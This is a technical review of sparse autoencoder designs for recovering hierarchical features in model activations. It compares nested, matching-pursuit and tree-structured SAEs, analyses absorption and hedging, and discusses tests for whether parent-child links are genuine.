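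In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues object that the first block of a nested dictionary is in effect a small dictionary, so its latents hedge. They conclude that nested SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The first block in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, well within the range of sizes where they found the most hedging.

The theorem about nested dropout gives another reason to expect that the first unit need not correspond to any single concept, even when the ordering is perfect. In a linear autoencoder, the best first direction is the one with the most variance, which generally mixes several correlated features.

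The larger prefixes do reduce the problem. Take the earlier inputs again, three quarters $p$ and one quarter $p + c$, with two latents and prefixes of one and two. If the dog latent contains some of $c$, the corgi latent can make up for this on corgis but not on the other dogs. The error on the other dogs therefore counts in both losses, while the error on corgis counts only in the smaller prefix's loss. If the smaller prefix's loss has weight $w$ and the full dictionary's loss has weight 1, the angle $\theta$ between the dog latent and $p$ satisfies

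$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{w}{1 + w}.$$

A latent trained alone learned about $0.96p + 0.29c$. With equal weights, the dog latent becomes $0.99p + 0.16c$, so the unwanted part is roughly half as large, and the corgi latent becomes $-0.16p + 0.99c$. Both directions are wrong, but they are exactly perpendicular. Bussmann and colleagues reported lower similarity between decoder directions as evidence that nested latents share less information, but this measure can't detect this kind of hedging.

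Giving the smaller prefix less weight would reduce hedging further, but it would also weaken the protection against absorption. If a share $\delta$ of "dog" moves into the corgi latent, the smaller prefix's error on a corgi rises from 1 to $1 + \delta^2$. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$ on the full dictionary, and a full reconstruction that stays perfect, training minimizes

$$w\,\delta^2 + \lambda\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right).$$

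The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.1$, with the two effects calculated separately. The hedging values exclude the sparsity penalty, and the absorption values are calculated assuming that the dog latent's direction is clean.

| Weight of the smaller prefix | Amount of $c$ per unit of $p$ in the dog latent | Share of "dog" absorbed on corgis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
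| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

No weight removes both hedging and absorption. Chanin and colleagues propose a variant of the nested SAE in which the researcher tunes the weight of each level to balance the two. They report that this brings the latents closer to single concepts, but that some of both problems remains.

Bussmann and colleagues had already tried weighting each level in proportion to the number of latents it added. For prefixes containing 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weights would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. This preserved the language model's predictions about as well as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE did, but absorption increased, as expected from the calculation, so they preferred equal weights. Their tests didn't measure hedging, so they would have missed any improvement in it from the unequal weights.

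In another experiment, they blocked the training signal from larger prefixes to earlier latents, so that each block learned only from its own prefix's loss. The first block then trained much like a separate small SAE, and each later block filled in what the earlier ones had missed. This reduced absorption at low L0, but the SAE preserved the language model's predictions less well and was worse at detecting and separating concepts. Hedging would help explain the declines, because the early latents, like frozen ones in a growing dictionary, could not correct their directions once later latents had learned the missing features.

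### Reusing the best early latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address a different weakness of nested SAEs, which is that separate training runs can produce different latents. Their method looks for a small core of latents that remain useful from one run to the next. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Train a nested SAE in which the core latents belong to every prefix.
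2. Score the latents in the core and the first block by how strongly they affect the language model's next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Start a new SAE with the selected latents as its core, copying and freezing only their encoder directions and resetting everything else.

The experiment ran seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. The final core consisted of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. A comparison SAE with a random core of the same size gradually stopped using that core, while the SAE with the selected core kept using its own, so the selection had found useful directions.

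SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary nested SAEs. In the main version, the sparsity limit applies only to latents outside the core, which may explain part of the improvement. A core latent can fire without taking a place from another latent, so having a specific latent absorb it gains nothing. However, a version with the usual limit on all latents showed similar overall trends. At the lowest L0 values, scores for how well another language model could explain the latents fell sharply.

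Freezing only the encoder directions lets the decoder start afresh in each cycle, so it can learn a direction less affected by hedging. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects the encoder and decoder about equally, so a core latent that has learned to detect a mixture of "dog" and "corgi" will keep detecting that mixture. Martin-Linares and Ling designed the method to improve consistency, not to remove hedging.

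The dictionary doesn't grow, although the general latents come first and carry over into later runs. Every cycle restarts at full size, and the core replaces some of the latents instead of adding to them. Finding the core takes a lot of compute because it requires repeated training, but training an SAE with an existing core takes no more compute than training an ordinary nested SAE.

### Sorting an ordinary dictionary

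A simpler way to get an ordered dictionary is to train an ordinary SAE and sort its latents afterwards. Reordering the latents doesn't change the full reconstruction, so a researcher can put the most important ones first and drop the rest when a smaller dictionary is enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compares this method with nested training. In progressive coding, the first $G$ latents should give a good reconstruction for any $G$.

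One study trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens. It then sorted the latents by their average squared value, which worked better than sorting by how often each one fired. Latents can be pruned because their importance falls steeply down the list. Over the middle of the list, the average squared value was roughly proportional to $1/r$ or fell slightly faster, where $r$ is a latent's rank. The thousandth latent would therefore be about a tenth as important as the hundredth.

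Nested training gave more accurate reconstructions than sorting at every size tested, but the first part of a large sorted SAE still often performed about as well as a separate SAE of that size. Sorting worked less well when the researchers kept only a small part of the dictionary. For example, the first 16,000 latents of a sorted 33,000-latent SAE did better than the first 16,000 of a 66,000-latent one. Peter and Søgaard attribute the difference to more feature splitting in the larger dictionary.

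However, the ordinary latents were easier to interpret. Peter and Søgaard had a language model write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict when the latent would fire. The predictions were less accurate for nested SAEs than for ordinary TopK SAEs. Within a nested SAE, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.74 for the smallest prefix and 0.57 for the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues found nested latents about as interpretable as ordinary ones, but they used a different layer, ten times as much training data and a different scoring method.

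Peter and Søgaard found that random prefix lengths improved their results, while Bussmann and colleagues found no benefit. The studies' different aims may explain this. Random lengths prepare a dictionary to be cut at any point, which progressive coding requires, but they don't necessarily make its concepts cleaner.

Sorting can make a dictionary smaller with little compute, but it is a weak way to recover a hierarchy because it can't repair the latents. If an ordinary SAE has learned a latent for "dog, except corgis", that latent will still miss corgis after it moves to the front of the list. None of Peter and Søgaard's measures tests for absorption, so they don't capture what Bussmann and colleagues present as the main benefit of nesting.

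### Nesting the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also call their method a Matryoshka SAE, but they nest the sets of active latents. They train it on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The SAE applies TopK several times to each input, with $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, and adds up the reconstruction errors. It can use the whole dictionary at every value of $k$.

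The order therefore depends on the input. A latent might be the strongest on one image and the twentieth strongest on another, so it has no fixed place between general and specific. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) describes an earlier method that sorts the units separately for each input and then applies a version of nested dropout to the sorted list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues either weighted every level equally or gave more weight to small values of $k$. After training, they removed the limit on active latents. The table compares SAEs with 6,144 latents on ImageNet photographs.

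| SAE | Latents at zero | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 64$ | 95% | 17.2% |
| TopK, $k = 256$ | 90% | 1.1% |
| Nested, more weight on small $k$ | 83% | 0.7% |
| Nested, equal weights | 75% | 0.2% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty of 0.003 | 65% | 0.4% |

With equal weights, the nested SAE was sparser and more accurate than this ReLU SAE. Compared with TopK, it gained accuracy by using more latents. Even the sparser nested version had 17% of its latents active, about 1,000 per image, which is far more than in the Gemma experiments.

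To test for a hierarchy, Zaigrajew and colleagues reconstructed each activation from its strongest latents and gradually added weaker ones. Reconstructions from SAEs trained with a small fixed $k$ stopped improving soon after the number of latents passed $k$, while those from the nested SAE kept improving. This shows that the nested SAE works well at many levels of sparsity, but not that its strongest latents are more general, since the strongest latent on a picture of a corgi could well be "corgi".

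This kind of nesting may encourage absorption. At $k = 1$, only one latent can fire, so a merged corgi latent reconstructs a corgi better than separate latents for $p$ and $c$ do. At $k = 2$, both versions reconstruct it perfectly, so the total loss favours the merged one. Prefix nesting discourages absorption, because the dog latent has to be useful for reconstruction even when the corgi latent is missing. Zaigrajew and colleagues' main experiments measured sparsity and accuracy rather than absorption, so they don't test this prediction.

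### Choosing latents one at a time

A standard SAE computes all its latents' values at once. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead built an encoder from matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time:

1. Start with the activation, minus a learned offset, as the residual.
2. Compare the residual with every latent's direction and choose the latent with the largest inner product.
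3. Use that inner product as the latent's value, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of steps.

Suppose an activation is $2p + c$, where $p$ and $c$ are the perpendicular unit directions of the dog and corgi latents. The activation's inner products with them are 2 and 1, so the encoder chooses the dog latent first and gives it the value 2. The residual is now $c$, so the second step chooses the corgi latent and gives it the value 1. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, so the next latent describes something that this one left out.

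The matching-pursuit SAE suits hierarchies in which parents and children have perpendicular directions but siblings may overlap. Costa and colleagues tested it on a tree of 20 features, 11 of them top-level, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A prefix-nested SAE kept parents and children apart but mixed a negative amount of each sibling into the others. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both kinds of relation when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but it too made mistakes when they overlapped strongly.

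Hedging can explain the negative amounts between siblings. If a dog latent contains a little of both "corgi" and "poodle", it adds some unwanted "poodle" to every corgi. The corgi latent can cancel this by including a negative amount of "poodle".

On activations from four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity. A researcher can also change the number of steps after training, because another step never increases the reconstruction error, whereas TopK SAEs can get worse when $k$ differs from its value in training. But matching pursuit needs more computation. If the encoder compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step, choosing 40 latents takes about 40 times as many comparisons as a standard encoder.

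The encoder chooses latents in order of strength rather than generality. If the activation were $p + 3c$, it would choose "corgi" before "dog". If the dictionary also contained the merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, that direction's inner product with $2p + c$ would be 2.12, so the encoder would choose it before the dog latent. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying hierarchical features rather than as a better SAE in general, and they warn that choosing the best latent at each step doesn't guarantee the best combination. Each step adds a latent to the description of one input, but the dictionary stays at its full size throughout training.

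## Can the tree be learned together with the features?

A nested dictionary puts general latents before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong under which general one. Three recent designs store these links in the dictionary and train the latents within the resulting tree, instead of looking for a tree afterwards. They differ mainly in how much training can rearrange the links.

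### A child as its parent plus an offset

The simplest of these designs builds on a finding about how language models represent categories. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies a model's last step, which gives every token a probability. Each token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ at this step, and adding a vector $v$ to the final activation changes the log odds of token $y_1$ against token $y_0$ by $v^\top(g(y_1) - g(y_0))$.

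A vector for "animal" ought to make animal words more likely without affecting whether the animal is a bird or a mammal. According to the formula, this requires all animal words to have the same inner product with the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that if such vectors exist, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\right).$$

The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus an offset at a right angle to it. The vectors for "mammal" and "fish" also include the animal vector and differ from "bird" only in their offsets. The earlier examples assumed the same arrangement, with $p$ for "dog" and $c$ for what "corgi" adds.

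Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each noun category's vector from 70% of its words, and the remaining words mostly had the predicted inner product with it. Adding the difference between the animal and plant vectors changed the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, although individual pairs varied considerably.

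The right angles may be less informative than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for categories of unrelated objects, and even for the random token vectors of an untrained model. Whitening, a rescaling that Park and colleagues apply first, is part of the cause because it makes most token vectors nearly perpendicular.

For example, suppose that four animal words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and two of them are birds. Averaging the vectors in each category gives (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) for "animal" and (½, ½, 0, 0) for "bird". Subtracting the animal vector from the bird vector gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the animal vector. The result would be the same if the four words were unrelated and any two of them formed the subcategory.

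One of Park and colleagues' controls addresses this problem. They drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so a child's words were no longer a subset of its parent's. The right angles remained for the real token vectors but disappeared when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. Overlapping word lists therefore don't fully explain the finding, but a right angle alone is weak evidence that two concepts are related.

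*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains the pattern by word statistics. Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. If this tendency depends only on distance in the tree, the main directions of variation among the word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later, much like the modes in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. In their account, the right angles are only approximate, and the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchy.

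The geometry is a reasonable starting point for a dictionary, but it comes from the final layer, and researchers usually train SAEs on internal layers. Park and colleagues leave the internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method covers only concepts with single-token names, which excludes "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player.

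Park and colleagues also argue that separate SAE latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions, because all three contain the animal vector. A dictionary with one latent for "animal" and others for the offsets would separate the concepts more cleanly.

### A small dictionary under each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues turned this idea into an architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent fires. The reconstruction is

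$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \left( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \right),$$

where $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the value and direction of general latent $j$. The calculation has four steps:

1. The main encoder computes a value for every general latent and keeps the $k$ largest.
2. For each general latent it keeps, the matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers.
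3. The small SAE reads these numbers and activates one of its 16 or 64 sublatents.
4. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ converts the result back to the full number of dimensions, and the model adds it to the general latent's contribution.

On a corgi, the dog latent would add $p$ and its corgi sublatent would add $c$. On a poodle, the dog latent would fire with a different sublatent. Only one sublatent fires at a time, which assumes that a dog belongs to one breed.

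This arrangement adds many latents with little extra computation. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a main encoder with 16,384 latents performs about 37.7 million multiplications per token. If $k$ is 32 and each small SAE works in four dimensions, the small SAEs together add about 0.6 million multiplications, or 1.6%. If each small SAE has 16 sublatents, the dictionary has 278,528 latents. A standard encoder of that size would need 17 times as many multiplications as the main encoder.

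Storage grows much faster than computation. A general latent's encoder and decoder directions contain 4,608 numbers, and its two projection matrices add 18,432, so the latent takes about five times as much memory as it would in a standard SAE.

The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction and, with a weight of 0.1, the error of the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Without the second term, a general latent could merely switch its small SAE on and off and have no useful direction of its own. This term works like the loss on the smaller prefix in a nested dictionary.

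Sublatents also reduce the incentive for absorption, because only the general latents count towards the limit $k$. A dog latent with a corgi sublatent takes up one of the $k$ places, the same as a single latent for the merged direction $p + c$, so merging the two doesn't free up a place. However, the architecture allows training to produce a general latent for corgis that fires instead of the dog latent.

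Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. With the same number of general latents, the hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than a standard one. A version with 64 sublatents per general latent matched a standard SAE that required four times as much computation. Absorption was also lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

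Another test compared 1,000 English passages with their French, Spanish and German translations. The researchers took the eight strongest latents for the last token of each passage. For each pair of languages compared, they counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two lists, so the count could range from 0 to 16. Between English and French, the average was 8.4 for the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 for the standard one. The hierarchical SAE shared more latents between languages, but about half still differed.

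The hierarchical SAE can activate 32 general latents and 32 sublatents on each input, while the standard SAE activates only 32 latents. Some of the hierarchical SAE's improvement in reconstruction quality may therefore come from having more active latents, rather than from arranging them in a tree.

The examples also show that the links between general latents and their sublatents don't always mean "is a kind of". A general latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, though divorce isn't a kind of marriage. Another for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place within it. The architecture requires only that a sublatent be useful when its parent fires, so a sublatent can learn any topic that often accompanies the parent.

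A sublatent stays under the same parent throughout training, even if its meaning changes. Every general latent also has the same number of sublatents, so the dog latent might have too few for all the breeds, while a latent for a single punctuation mark might need few or no sublatents.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) point out in *Digging Deeper* that the design could have more than two levels if each sublatent had its own small SAE, but they tested only two. They used a similar SAE to find new concepts in image models that already had labels for some broad ones. On artificial kitchen scenes, it found ingredients such as apples and varieties such as red apples. A model trained on these concepts detected both levels about equally well, with average scores of 0.80 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

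### Four dictionaries that share a tree

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let training change the links as well. They train four SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the whole activation and has a target L0 of 50. A latent in one SAE can have a parent in the next smaller SAE, so the links form separate trees up to four levels deep.

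Two mechanisms tie parents to their children. One is an extra term in the loss:

$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{4} L_\ell(x) + \rho \sum_{i} \Big\lVert f_i(x) - \sum_{j \in C_i} f_j(x) \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

$L_\ell$ is the ordinary loss of each SAE, $f_i(x)$ is what latent $i$ contributes to the reconstruction (its value times its direction), and $C_i$ is the set of its children. The second sum covers every latent that has children and penalises any difference between the parent's contribution and the sum of its children's, with a weight $\rho$ of 0.01.

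The other mechanism is random swapping, which replaces a parent's contribution to the reconstruction with the sum of its children's contributions at a rate of 5% during training. After a swap, the reconstruction stays accurate only if that sum is close to the parent's contribution.

The extra loss term can encourage hedging, a drawback that the design of Muchane and colleagues avoids. Each of the four SAEs has to reconstruct a corgi in full, so the children of a dog latent may together contribute $p + c$. A clean parent contributes only $p$, and the term penalizes the difference, $c$. Training can reduce this penalty by hedging, which means mixing some of $c$ into the parent. The term's small weight limits this pressure, but the term does not protect against the hedging that already occurs in small dictionaries.

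Every 5,000 steps, the method pauses training and reassigns the parents. Each latent gets the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which have no parent until the next update. One pass over the 100 million training activations takes about 98,000 steps, enough for roughly 19 updates. Measuring similarity by decoder directions or joint firing instead made almost no difference to the results.

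Luo and colleagues compared their method with four SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives their scores on the first-letter test for absorption, where higher is better and 1 means no absorption.

| Dictionary size | Linked SAEs | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 | 0.901 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 | 0.844 |

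At the largest size, the links halved absorption, from 0.156 to 0.078. Reconstruction hardly changed: the variance explained fell from 71.2% to 71.0%. At the smallest size there was little absorption to remove, and the linked SAE did slightly worse.

Luo and colleagues did not design the method to reduce absorption. A possible explanation for the reduction is that the smaller SAEs keep general latents such as "starts with S", which also fire on the word "short". The children of such a latent must add up to its contribution on "short" too, so if a general child does not fire, the loss increases unless another child fires in its place.

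To test the links, the researchers predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did. They counted the parents for which this prediction was wrong, a measure called the Hamming distance.

| Version | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 |
| No random swapping | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| A parent for every latent | 24.0 |
| Parents fixed early in training | 24.2 |
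| No parent–child loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

The parent–child loss makes the largest difference, partly because it trains parents to match the sum of their children, which is close to what the test measures. The result for fixed parents is more useful for understanding growth. If a method groups latents early and never regroups them, the links fit the finished latents less well.

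Children can still fire without their parents, because the method has no gate to prevent it. Average activation coverage in Gemma was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the separate SAEs. In Qwen3 4B it was only 0.35, compared with 0.31, so the typical child fired without its parent about two thirds of the time. The links there hardly describe a hierarchy in which parents cover their children. Luo and colleagues acknowledge some mismatches between parents and children, and say it is unclear whether the method or the activations cause them.

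### Moving unused latents to new parents

*Tree SAE*, by Cao, Nhat and colleagues, combines a gate with links that can change. It places all the latents in one dictionary and divides them into two or four levels. A latent can have a parent in any earlier level, or it can attach directly to an imaginary root that is always active. The gate sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is silent:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ fires or is the root,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

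The main part of the loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a nested dictionary whose prefixes end at level boundaries. Only the gate and the links are therefore new.

A child latent can't fire without its parent, so if "corgi" is a child of "dog", the corgi latent can't completely absorb the dog latent. But a corgi latent could still attach to the root instead and absorb "dog" from there. The gate also allows a parent to fire very weakly while its child contributes most of the reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports both complete and gradual absorption in SAEs trained on images.

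The gate gives every link an activation coverage of 1.0, whether or not the two concepts are related. Cao and colleagues therefore want the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept as well, and they intend the loss over levels to encourage this.

The gate also makes dead latents more likely. A child of a parent that rarely fires gets very little training signal, even if it might be useful under another parent. The method therefore moves dead latents to parents that seem to need more children.

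For each possible parent $p$, the method adds up the loss on all inputs where $p$ fires. The total, $C_p$, is high if the parent fires often or if the reconstruction is poor when it does. If $p$ has $k_p$ children, each child's share of this loss is $C_p / k_p$. The method chooses the numbers of children to make the smallest share as large as possible. It does this by assigning children one at a time, each to the parent where the new share, $C_p/(k_p + 1)$, would be largest.

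Suppose we have six children to assign, and the accumulated losses are 100 for a punctuation latent, 60 for a dog latent and 28 for a French-text latent. The table shows the share available from each parent at each step.

| Child | Punctuation | Dog | French | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 28 | Punctuation |
| Second | 50 | 60 | 28 | Dog |
| Third | 50 | 30 | 28 | Punctuation |
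| Fourth | 33.3 | 30 | 28 | Punctuation |
| Fifth | 25 | 30 | 28 | Dog |
| Sixth | 25 | 20 | 28 | French |

The punctuation latent should have three children, the dog latent two and the French latent one. This division makes the smallest share as large as possible, at 28. Giving punctuation four children and dogs two, for example, would reduce it to 25.

These numbers are only targets, because the method doesn't move a latent unless it has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. If each parent had two children and one of the French latent's children had been inactive that long, the method would move it to the punctuation latent. If all six children were active, none would move, even though the division didn't match the target.

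The accumulated loss is a rough guide to where more detail would help. When several parents fire on the same input, the whole error is added to each parent's loss, including the part unrelated to its concept. A latent that fires on a large share of all tokens would therefore get many children regardless of its meaning. The method does exclude parents that fire less than once in 50,000 tokens.

Reallocation begins after 3,000 training steps and becomes less frequent later. Halfway through training, the method attaches all remaining dead latents to the root, where no gate restricts them. This gives them another chance to learn something but removes them from the hierarchy.

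Cao and colleagues tested reallocation on a four-level dictionary with an L0 of 32. After 40,000 steps, almost no latents were dead at any level with reallocation, while 8% of the third level remained dead without it. They concede, however, that their SAEs have many dead latents compared with other designs, which they attribute to the rigid tree.

A difference in training may explain this apparent contradiction. The reallocation test used the usual extra loss against dead latents at every level, while the main experiments used it only at the first. Cao and colleagues restricted the loss to the first level because this improved reconstruction, even though it left more latents dead.

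The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of 24,576 latents, with L0 between 32 and 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as nested SAEs, and clearly less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both nested and TopK SAEs. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the links connected related concepts. For each child, they trained a linear classifier to find the direction of its concept in the activations, and counted a link as correct if both parent and child were among the five latents closest to that direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more correct pairs than the other designs, though some links still failed the test. The links in the tree were slightly more accurate than pairs found in the same SAEs by looking for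 latents that fire together. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the latents the method learns, and the stored links add a little more.

Children of the same parent fired together in less than 3% of cases, so they mostly divided the parent's inputs between them. In further tests at different dictionary sizes, the advantage over nested SAEs on absorption and splitting was clearest at about 6,000 latents. At 49,000, the two designs performed about equally well.

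### What training can change

The three designs fix different parts of the tree before training begins.

| | Small SAE under each latent | Four linked SAEs | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Two | Four | Two or four |
| Latents at each level | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Children per parent | Fixed at 16 or 64 | Can vary | Can vary |
| Which latents can change parent | None | All below the top level | Dead latents only |
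| Can a child fire without its parent? | No | Yes | No, unless attached to the root |

The designs with a gate guarantee that parents cover their children, but restrict how the links can change. Luo and colleagues' method can move any child at any update because the links affect only the loss. Moving an active child in a Tree SAE would immediately change when it can fire, which would disrupt the reconstruction. Restricting moves to dead latents avoids this, but a latent under the wrong parent then stays there as long as it keeps firing.

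None of the designs lets a latent have two parents, so a concept such as "police dog" needs either a single parent or two latents. Only Luo and colleagues' method regularly leaves specific latents out of the tree when they fit no parent well, and their Hamming distances suggest that this helps.

In all three designs, training can rearrange the tree or change what its latents mean, but the number of latents stays constant. Coarse and fine latents train together from the start, so these experiments can't show whether learning the coarse ones first would help. The graph method of Shen and colleagues also adds latents during training.

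Tree SAE's reallocation is nevertheless close to growing the dictionary. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so moving it to a parent with a high loss has much the same effect as adding a new latent there. A growing dictionary could use the same rule to decide where to add latents, and it would not have to store or compute them before they were needed. It would also need a way to move latents that are still active, since the parents available early in training may not be the best ones later.

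## How can one tell whether a learned hierarchy is real?

Researchers usually accept a link between two latents if its activation coverage is high, but high coverage can easily occur by accident, so recent work adds other tests. In the broadest comparison so far, which applied several of these tests to six SAE designs, the hierarchies were mostly shallow, and parents often weakened as their children grew stronger.

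### Where activation coverage misleads

*Tree SAE* gives two examples of misleading coverage from its own dictionaries. In one, a latent fired on 20% of the test tokens, which had no recognisable meaning in common. Its direction was close to the main direction of variation in the activations. Many latents with clear meanings fired only when it did, so by the coverage test it was the parent of them all.

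Another latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three latents passed the coverage test as its children. Two represented narrower cases of time, but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". It passed because the time latent also fired very weakly on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

Comparing coverage with the parent's overall frequency helps with the first problem. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) built a graph of 114,762 parent–child pairs from an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on vectors that represent whole texts. A parent had to fire at least five times as often on the child's inputs as on inputs in general. A latent that fires on 20% of inputs can meet this requirement only if it fires on all of the child's inputs, and a more frequent latent can never meet it. The child also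 had to fire on at most half of the parent's inputs, which excludes near-duplicates. But neither rule deals with weak firing, so the political latent could still pass.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, take strength into account when they build a graph from a trained SAE. Their version of coverage for parent $p$ and child $c$ is

$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ fires}} f_c(x)},$$

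where $f_c(x)$ is the child's value on input $x$. They accept a link if $C_{pc}$ reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a child fires on three inputs with values 5, 4 and 1, and the parent fires on the first two. Ordinary coverage is 0.67, but weighted coverage is 0.9, because the child's weak firing counts for less. The formula ignores the parent's value, however, so a parent that barely fires still counts in full.

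Wittenmayer and colleagues worked with small patches of each image. Cows often appear in photographs of fields, so latents for "cow" and "field" would often fire on the same photograph, but less often on the same patch. In a user study of about 1,000 latents, with five people rating each, they found the links mostly accurate. Some links connect a whole to its parts, such as "turtle" to "turtle shell". Coverage can't distinguish a part of a turtle from a kind of turtle, because the turtle latent may fire on both.

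### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition, that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. If $d_c^*$ is the direction of that concept, as found by the linear classifier described earlier, the score for a link is

$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Both latents must point towards the concept for the score to be high.

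This condition rules out both false parents. The time latent scored well with its two real children but poorly with the political latent. The latent that fired on a fifth of all tokens pointed less towards its supposed children's concepts than thousands of other latents did.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough alone either. One of the time latent's real children represents "Monday", but a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", was closer to the Monday direction than the time latent was. Without the coverage requirement, the number-prefix latent would have looked like the better parent.

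The score also depends on the classifier. In the toy example, a corgi is $p + c$, another dog is $p$, and anything else is 0. If dogs are rare, the difference between the average corgi and the average other input is close to $p + c$, so both latents score about 0.71. But the classifier with the widest margin between corgis and everything else points along $c$ alone, since $p$ doesn't help separate corgis from other dogs. With that classifier, the correct parent would score 0. So a low score is weaker evidence against a link than a high score is for it.

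### Six requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues argue that a hierarchy should meet several requirements at once. Each latent must be interpretable to begin with. The other requirements concern the links:

- **Abstractness:** a child should be more specific than its parent.
- **Sibling similarity:** the children of one parent should resemble one another.
- **Activation implication:** the parent should fire whenever the child does, which is the same as activation coverage.
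- **Activation dominance:** when both fire, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child.
- **Refinement frequency:** when the parent fires, at least one of its children should often fire too.
- **Conditional correlation:** among inputs where at least one child fires, the parent should be stronger when the strongest child is stronger.

Grandien and colleagues measure how specific a latent is by averaging the similarity between pairs of inputs, giving more weight to inputs on which the latent activates strongly. A latent for corgis should score higher than one for dogs, because photographs of corgis are more alike. The abstractness score is the share of links in which the child is more specific than the parent. For the official ImageNet hierarchy, the score was 94%.

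The other measures use the latents' values directly. Here are some invented values for a dog latent and its two children on six photographs.

| Photograph | Dog | Corgi | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

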